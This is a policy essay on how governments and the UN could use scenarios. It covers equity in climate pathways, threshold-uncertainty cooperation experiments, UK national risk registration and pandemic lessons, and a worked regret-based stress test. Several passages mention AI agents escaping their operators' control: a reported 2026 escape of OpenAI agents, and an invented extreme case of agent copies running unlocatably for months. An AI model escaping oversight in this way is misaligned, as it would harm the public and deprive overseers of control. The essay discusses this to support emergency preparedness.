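### Whose growth do the scenarios assume?

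A set of scenarios can favour some governments over others even if no government has edited it. Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024), in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, examined 556 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C. Current inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue to 2050 in all of them.

*Equity Assessment of Global Mitigation Pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri, 2023), an earlier summary of the work, reports that average income in 2050 is about $9,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $18,000 in South Asia, lower than in developed countries today. A North American uses six to eight times as much energy as someone in sub-Saharan Africa. Developing countries also provide 65–85% of the carbon removal before the world reaches net zero in the 1.5°C scenarios.

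The three researchers, writing for negotiators, objected that developed countries were urging others to include averages from these scenarios in climate decisions without the underlying assumptions. The IPCC warns that most of the scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity, but the researchers consider that warning too weak. African Arguments' *Modelling injustice* reports that India raised the issue in IPCC sessions in 2022, and that the African Group and another bloc of developing countries raised it at the 2023 climate conference. It also reports that Africa cuts emissions by 80% by 2030 in the scenarios, compared with 50–55% in North America and Europe.

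Many of the modellers accept much of this criticism. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, acknowledge that modelling groups are mostly in Europe, North America and Japan, and that cost-minimising models often find the cheapest emissions cuts in regions with the least money and weakest institutions to make them. Their main defence is that where emissions can be cut most cheaply is a separate question from who should pay. *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* similarly describes the pathways as "agnostic" about who finances them. Rich countries could pay for solar plants in poor ones, but Pachauri and colleagues put the required transfers at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars and concede that these are politically contested.

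They also point out that in the middle-of-the-road society, which most studies use, income inequality falls about twice as fast as it has recently. A scenario can therefore look unjust as a plan even if it looks optimistic as a description of where the world is heading. Much of the disagreement arises because Kanitkar and colleagues want scenarios that negotiators could fairly adopt, whereas the modellers mostly set out to find how to meet a temperature goal at low cost.

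Kanitkar and colleagues have the stronger case on regional results, which nobody should read as national targets. Their criticism is weaker against the global 43% figure, because the world can emit only a limited amount of CO₂ for a given temperature, however countries share it. Pachauri and colleagues recommend deciding how to share the effort before running the models, instead of correcting the results afterwards.

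The same bias could enter an AI scenario unnoticed. For example, a library might include an agreement that froze every country's computing power for AI at today's level. The scenario might be a good test of safety, but it would also make the dominance of the United States and China permanent. The scientific body should publish a second version with the same global total distributed differently, so that governments could debate the total and its distribution separately.

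### Does a known danger line make groups cooperate?

Scientists might help negotiators more by identifying where disaster begins. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played a game for real money in groups of ten.

Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal amount, neither of which was binding. They then made their actual contributions in private.

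When everyone knew the threshold, cooperation was in each player's own interest. If all ten players contributed 15 chips each, the group reached the threshold of 150 exactly. A player who held back five expensive chips would save €5 but lose €15 in the resulting catastrophe.

In other groups the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, which a spinning wheel decided afterwards. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Its value to the buyer, in euros, was

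$$0.01 \times 15 + 0.05 = 0.20,$$

so an expensive chip was a bad purchase at €1. For the group as a whole it was worth ten times as much, or €2. Everyone would have gained if all had contributed the maximum, but each player did better by leaving it to the others.

Barrett and Dannenberg also varied the loss, which in some groups was a random amount between €10 and €20. Ten groups played each version:

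| Threshold | Loss | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average group target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 8 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Known | Uncertain | 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Uncertain | Known | 0 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Players who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more, then contributed about half of what they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, a single player had contributed far less than pledged.

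Better science would have to be very precise to help groups cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg in which no group avoided catastrophe when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but 40% did when it lay between 145 and 155. Hurlstone and colleagues ran a ten-round game in which the threshold could at first be anywhere from $0 to $240, and players learned halfway through that it lay within a narrower range. Cooperation increased, though not reliably, when the new range was $108 to $132, but not when it was $84 to $156.

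The players were mostly students with small sums at stake, and unlike states, they all had the same resources and faced the same loss in both experiments. Still, the pattern resembles the climate talks, in which governments agreed on a goal, pledged less than it required and may deliver less than they pledged.

### What if nobody knows the line?

Nobody has established a level of AI capability at which catastrophe begins, and governments do not agree that such a level exists. METR's time horizon measures what agents can do but does not identify the level at which they become dangerous, and its margin of error is far wider than the ranges that helped the students.

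Players cooperated just as well without knowing exactly how much they could lose, so more vivid accounts of how bad a loss of control could be may change little. But every player knew that missing the threshold would cost at least €10. A government that doubts there is any danger at all might therefore learn more from a severe scenario.

Agreement is also harder for AI than for emissions because one developer in one country might be enough to cause a disaster. In the game, as with the climate, the total contribution decided the outcome. With AI, even a known danger line could fail to protect everyone, much as one player was enough to ruin a group in the game.

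Barrett and Dannenberg advise negotiators to change the incentives instead of relying on fear of the threshold. Members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it, so staying out became expensive. Under the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships, governments set technical standards for tankers, and adopting these standards became more worthwhile as more countries did so.

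An AI equivalent might be a shared security standard for agents, where governments bar agents that don't meet it from their payment systems. A developer could ignore this rule if only one small country adopted it, but not if it covered half the world's customers. Negotiators could use a library to test this arrangement and a voluntary pledge against the same scenarios, and to see how many countries would have to join before complying became profitable for a developer.

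### Geneva and New York

At the UN, a scenario library would most naturally be used in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the UN Panel presents its annual report. Governments had only five days to read the first report before the Geneva session opened, and its sketch of future AI included no dates and gave them little to negotiate over.

The Dialogue could not have turned a Panel finding into an obligation in any case. The United Nations describes it as a forum for sharing practices and building common understanding, with no power to regulate or enforce. Its advantage is that it is open to more countries than earlier processes reached. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance, and all of them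 can attend the Dialogue.

The second session is due in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. The UN says the session will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for both the Panel and the Dialogue. But the UN also places that review in the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. If both dates hold, governments could discuss a few draft scenarios in May and take any definitions they accepted to the review several months later.

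### What a library could do in talks

**Common terms** are the easiest thing for a library to supply. At the launch of the Panel's report, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Gill said that decision-makers now had a shared scientific language, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. There is still no agreed meaning for phrases such as "month-long task". Governments should have little reason to contest defining a month as 167 working hours, because that definition makes no state look bad. They will contest terms that sort countries into groups, as they did in Berlin, so a library should use as few of those as possible.

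**Conditional commitments** let governments agree on a response without first agreeing on what will happen. For example, they could promise that if two independent evaluators find that a public model completes month-long software tasks 80% of the time, every state with a frontier developer will require outside testing before the next release. Unlike the 43%, this commitment specifies the event, the action and the states that must act.

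Such a trigger replaces an unknown danger line with a known legal one, but crossing the legal line causes no automatic loss. Governments would have to attach a penalty, such as losing access to one another's markets, or the promise would be as easy to break as the students' pledges. A state whose developer was about to cross the line would also have a strong reason to dispute the measurement. Negotiators should therefore agree on the version of the test, the evaluators and a procedure for disputes before anyone knows whose model will reach the line first.

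Intermediate targets might also help. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups had to reach a first threshold halfway through the game, and this modestly increased their chance of reaching the final one.

**Rehearsing a joint response** to an incident requires less agreement about the future. Officials from several countries could work through the worse version of the PHP attack, in which hospitals lose their appointment systems, and find out who may share technical details and who must approve a shutdown. No government will want to play the country where the attack began, so the organisers can invent that country and rotate the roles. They should still use participants' real laws and contact lists, or officials will practise procedures they don't have. Six months later, the organisers should check what each government has changed. The exercise achieved little if nobody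 has appointed a contact point or altered a reporting rule.

**Showing each state its own exposure** is the use of scenarios most open to the objection that governments will contest unflattering ones. A finance ministry may reject an outside estimate that half of its country's call-centre jobs will disappear, particularly if investors can read it. The library could publish a default estimate and let the government run its own figures privately. Any version the government wanted others to rely on would be open to inspection.

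National versions of a scenario also have to be consistent with global limits. Pachauri and colleagues warn that national climate scenarios are hard to reconcile if they ignore the global limit on carbon. Similarly, fifty governments could each assume a reasonable supply of advanced chips, but together assume more than the world's factories can make.

Knowing its exposure could also make a state less cooperative. The students all faced the same loss, but governments may not. A government that learns it would lose little from an AI incident abroad, or would gain from a rival's difficulties, has less reason to pay for preventing one. Organisers can't stop governments from making that calculation, but they could show how it changes when the incident spreads through shared software or a common cloud provider, because a country that looks safe on its own may depend on one that is not.

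## How do governments use scenarios in national risk assessment?

Scenarios are most likely to affect spending when they are part of a national risk register, because officials use the register's worst cases to decide how many vaccines, generators and trained staff to have ready. The choice of scenario can therefore matter a great deal. Before COVID-19, Britain had planned mainly for influenza, and it is still changing its methods as a result. British officials also have AI scenarios for testing policies, but there is no public record of these changing a decision.

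### How the British register works

The UK government assesses national risks in a classified document and publishes an external version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 95 risks, from heatwaves to attacks on satellites. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the method.

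A government department is responsible for each risk. Its officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, and a panel of experts with an independent chair reviews the result.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
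| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

Impact has seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and the environment, and the most severe consequences have the most influence on the score. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Scores can change even when the danger has not. For example, the impact score for a failure of water infrastructure rose to 5 in 2026 because analysts found that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought.

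Officials then compare the resources the worst cases would require with those the country has. In 2026 they did this for 23 response capabilities, and a separate team challenged their answers for the first time, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Much of this planning applies whatever the cause of the emergency, since a hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or a hacker cut the supply.

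Two risks with the same likelihood score may not be equally likely. The government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious risks over two, because malicious threats change faster. If the chance stays the same from year to year, a probability of $p$ over two years becomes

$$1-(1-p)^{5/2}$$

over five. A malicious risk in the 5–25% band therefore has a 12–51% chance of happening within five years.

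AI agents that escape their operators' control don't fit either category well. Nobody intends the harm, so officials would presumably use the five-year period. But the reason for the shorter period applies at least as strongly to these agents, because their time horizon would double more than 16 times in five years at METR's latest rate.

### Where AI appears

The British government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. Officials assess them by a different method from the one used for the register, which is for acute risks, or distinct events that need an emergency response. Departments must still show how chronic risks could make acute ones worse. AI, for example, makes cyberattacks faster and lets less skilled people launch them.

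Defence Online (2026) counts seven new risks in the 2026 edition. They include interference in British democracy, a cyberattack on water infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the global IT outage of July 2024. None of the new risks described in the guide starts with an AI system acting against its operator's wishes.

In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about adding loss of control to the register (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He wrote that all risks on the register were under review, and that the technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

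Classifying AI as a chronic risk made more sense before the summer of 2026. A gradual fall in young people's employment is a chronic problem, but the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer was an event, and a worse one would need an emergency response. By October the government was preparing for such an emergency. The Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. On the same day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a specialist capability to respond to such incidents. Somani, Friedman and colleagues had argued for emergency protocols more than a year earlier, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025).

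AI should therefore appear in both documents. A library's event scenarios could supply a draft worst case for the register, but scoring its likelihood would be harder. The UN Panel declined to estimate the probability of a severe loss of control, and a single likelihood band would imply knowledge that nobody has. Officials could instead enter a range of bands and explain why it is wide. They would also have to decide how much harm counts as serious. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first among the ten gaps in its contents list.

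### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry, concluded in its first report in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2017 National Risk Register shows how that could happen. In its influenza scenario, up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died, while in its scenario for other emerging diseases, several thousand fell ill and up to 100 died. COVID-19, which belonged to the second category, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

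Anyone planning for a severe pandemic before 2020 was therefore planning for influenza. The government had stockpiled influenza drugs, which don't work against a coronavirus, but could not test people and trace their contacts on a large scale. The Inquiry found that planners relied too heavily on a single worst case, and that they concentrated on coping with a pandemic's effects and thought too little about preventing them. Using a worst case encourages this focus because planners start from its death toll.

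The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and looking at prevention, at how risks combine and at the effects on vulnerable people. The government has made several changes:

- The pandemic worst case now allows for all five routes by which diseases spread, instead of assuming influenza.
- In Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, ministries and local responders rehearsed over three main days. The early findings went into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026.
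- The Cabinet Office has committed to independent panels that will examine plans for the largest emergencies, and ran a pilot in December 2025. The Inquiry had wanted a permanent statutory body, which would be harder for a government to ignore.
- Officials are reviewing the whole method of risk assessment, including whether to use several scenarios for a risk. They will apply the results from 2027, at least two and a half years after the Inquiry reported.

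The recommendation about multiple scenarios matters most for AI, but its implementation is the least complete. Some hazards have several entries, but mainly for different causes, such as flooding from rivers, tides and surface water. In the new pandemic scenario, up to 50% of people fall ill, the same share as in the 2017 influenza scenario, although the guide warns that the real figure could be higher or lower. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) also built its first assessment of health risks around a reasonable worst case for each hazard.

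### One worst case or several

In *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2020*, the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection described significant, major and extreme versions of each hazard. It worked out the major version in detail and used it to compare hazards. The published comparison still rests on one scenario per hazard, but planners can also see what a smaller or larger event would involve. For deliberate acts, the office judged how plausible an attack was instead of estimating its frequency. This approach might also suit AI incidents with few precedents.

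An AI entry on the Swiss pattern could look like this (the events are invented):

| Version | What happens | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Agents disrupt one hospital group for two days | A contact at the developer who answers at night |
| Major | Payment and appointment systems fail across the country for a week | Legal power to order a shutdown |
| Extreme | Copies of the agents keep running for months on computers that nobody can locate | Services that can run without a network |

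A government that planned only for the extreme version of a scenario might spend heavily on offline services without finding out whom to call at the developer. If it planned only for the smallest version, it might lack the legal power to order a shutdown when it needed one.

Scenarios that vary a single hazard would not cover emergencies that happen together. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested in its comments on the register that the government examine combinations such as an attack on a NATO member during cyberattacks on Britain's electricity and telecommunications. Combined emergencies are a particular concern with AI because one widely used model can fail in hospitals, banks and ministries at the same time.

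### What have the British AI scenarios changed?

The Government Office for Science recommends three ways to use its AI scenarios. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, separating what Britain controls from what it can only influence. In a stress test, they consider a policy under each of the five scenarios, note who gains and loses, and decide what to change now. In a shock test, they ask how an unexpected event would disrupt a policy or push the world from one scenario towards another.

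Backcasting is useful only if people agree on the goal. Officials might agree that every hospital should be able to work for a week without its AI systems, and then plan the training and paper records this would need. They would probably not agree on how many jobs AI should replace.

The Department of Health and Social Care provides the only detailed case. It adapted the scenarios by keeping only the three with advanced AI, because it considered deployment the real question. It redefined security as whether the rules could manage risks without making British organisations less competitive, and global cooperation partly as whether Britain builds its AI or buys it. The redefined list omits labour displacement, though the department did examine effects on staff.

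The department extended each scenario into the future to put more strain on the health system. It asked the same questions about all three, such as whether the system was ready and who would capture the value. It then analysed anonymised transcripts of its interviews for recurring themes.

The department set out to test its strategies, but the Government Office for Science says the department used the interview findings to refine the scenarios. The published account includes no example of a plan that failed, or of a budget or decision that changed. The broader claim that departments have used the scenarios "widely" also comes without such examples.

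Expert briefings and a real incident seem to have influenced the UK government's major announcements of autumn 2026 more than any scenario did. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham bases his warning about self-improving AI on conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. He also ordered a review of every department's cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that appeared to involve AI tools.

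However, the scenarios may have had an influence that nobody recorded. Staff from the AI Security Institute, which briefs the Prime Minister, helped to write them. In March, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress. That is also the premise of Take-Off, but he could have got the idea from many places. Departments could detect such influence by writing down a planned decision before a stress test and checking a year later whether it had changed. Without such a record, the Government Office for Science can't know which of its scenarios are worth maintaining.

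### A worked stress test

Suppose a government is deciding what to do about AI agents. It can wait, it can monitor them and pass reserve powers that ministers could activate later, or it can restrict them now. Officials score each policy under slow, steady and fast AI progress. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| Policy | Slow | Steady | Fast | Largest regret | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
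| Wait | 10 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 9.2 |
| Monitor, with reserve powers | 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 7.85 |
| Restrict now | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 3.45 |

A policy's regret is the gap between its score in a scenario and the best score that any policy achieves there. Under fast progress, restricting has the best score, 9, and waiting scores 0, so waiting has a regret of 9. Monitoring's regret is never more than 4 in any scenario, so a government that wants to minimize its largest regret will choose monitoring.

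The expected scores assume a 90% chance of slow progress and 5% for each of the others. For waiting, this gives

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 0 = 9.2,$$

and waiting wins.

Both calculations are correct. Waiting will probably score 2 points more than monitoring, and with these probabilities that gain outweighs the small chances of scoring 4 or 5 points less. The regret rule ignores probabilities, so a scenario with a 5% chance counts as much as one with a 90% chance. Two officials who agree on every score could therefore choose different policies if one trusts the 90% estimate and the other doesn't.

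They may not need to agree on an exact figure. If slow progress has probability $p$ and the other two scenarios split the rest equally, the expected scores are $2 + 8p$ for waiting and $6.5 + 1.5p$ for monitoring. Waiting is better than monitoring only if $p$ is above about 69%, and restricting is best only if $p$ is below about 17%. With the probabilities that Karger's economists gave to slow, moderate and rapid progress, monitoring would score 7.6 and waiting 5.8.

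The regret rule has its own weakness, because the result depends on which scenarios and policies officials include. If they left out slow progress, as the health department did, restricting would win, with a largest regret of 2 against 4 for monitoring. Adding a policy can also change the winner. Suppose someone proposes a total ban that scores 0 under both slow and steady progress and 13 under fast progress. The ban's largest regret is 10, so it would not win. But it raises monitoring's largest regret to 8, and restricting, still at 7, becomes the winner. Officials should check whether such changes would alter their choice before they present it to a minister.

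### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems where people cannot agree on the probabilities. As in scenario discovery, analysts search many model runs for the conditions in which a proposed policy fails, but they then change the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again. They want a policy that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Decision-makers consider probabilities late in the process, when they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different policy. The 69% above is one such threshold.

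In the worked example, monitoring has the smallest maximum regret only if it scores more than 2 under fast progress. That score depends on whether ministers could activate the reserve powers in time. If approval took nine months, the time horizon of AI agents would grow almost sixfold at METR's latest rate. Analysts would therefore send the policy back to add powers that take effect within days of a defined event, then score it again. Revising the policy this way is more useful than arguing at length over whether slow progress has a 60% or an 80% chance.

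Water planners have used the method on real plans. *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change for water management agencies in the American west* (Lempert and Groves, 2010) tested a Southern California water agency's plan. The plan did badly when the climate became drier, less water soaked into the ground and climate change reduced imported supplies. Plans that used water more efficiently, and added investment if monitoring showed a need, did better.

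The water agency had a simulation model of supply and demand. AI has no trusted equivalent, so for now a ministry would have to rely on expert scores like those in the table. It could still vary those scores systematically. Even with this simple version, the health department could have reported which of its plans failed and under what conditions.

### Countries without their own analysts

Many governments have nobody who could do this work for AI. In the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University compares four ways to divide the work between the UN and governments. The last column of the table below adds what each would require of a small ministry.

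| Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Example | What a small ministry must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN, for the whole world | The IPCC | Work out what the results mean locally |
| UN | UN, country by country | Food security classification | Check the findings |
| Government | Government, and then the UN combines the results | The World Health Organization's monitoring of epidemic risks | Produce a full assessment |
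| UN | Government | The World Bank's climate data portal | Analyse shared data |

Fournier-Tombs expects the UN Panel to begin with a global assessment and suggests adding national ones later. Because the Panel analyses existing research, an observatory such as the OECD's or UNESCO's could monitor individual countries for it. That seems right for countries with little capacity, because if they had to write their own assessments from the start, those that most needed help would probably submit the weakest reports or none.

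The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) sorts areas into five phases, from minimal food insecurity to famine, and areas in phase three or above need urgent action. A national working group of government officials, UN agencies and charities usually weighs the evidence and agrees on a phase, although Fournier-Tombs describes the UN as doing the assessment. Independent experts review famine classifications. A small government therefore takes part in the analysis without providing all the expertise.

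AI assessments could work the same way, with visiting analysts and local officials using a common scale. The scale would be harder to design because nobody has agreed on a measure of harm from AI comparable to famine's numerical thresholds for hunger, child malnutrition and deaths. A working group could start with dependence, which is easier to measure. It could ask what share of hospitals, payment systems and government offices would stop working if one foreign supplier cut off its AI, and how long staff would need to restore a basic service by hand.

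Governments may also dislike the findings. In December 2024, Sudan's government withdrew from the food security system just before the system reported that famine was spreading there. An AI library would need a rule for such cases. For example, it could let outside experts publish an assessment without the government's approval as long as they print its objections.

Fournier-Tombs also argues that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk. This is true of failures in systems the country itself uses, but it could still face AI-assisted attacks from abroad or lose call-centre work because foreign clients have automated it. Its risk register should begin with what others might do with AI.

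Small governments can also borrow from larger ones. The Welsh Government works with four local forums to adapt the British risk assessment to Wales, which takes far less work than writing a new one. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. This could be valuable, but a country that relies on one ally for testing also adopts that ally's view of which risks matter, so it should compare the advice with the Panel's.

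A ministry with two analysts should start with a few event scenarios from a shared library rather than a list of everything that could go wrong. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already contains about 1,600 risks. The analysts could take five scenarios, replace the numbers with local ones and look for consequences that recur. If four of the five end with hospitals unable to reach their records, paper backups are worth buying even before the ministry has decided which event is most likely.
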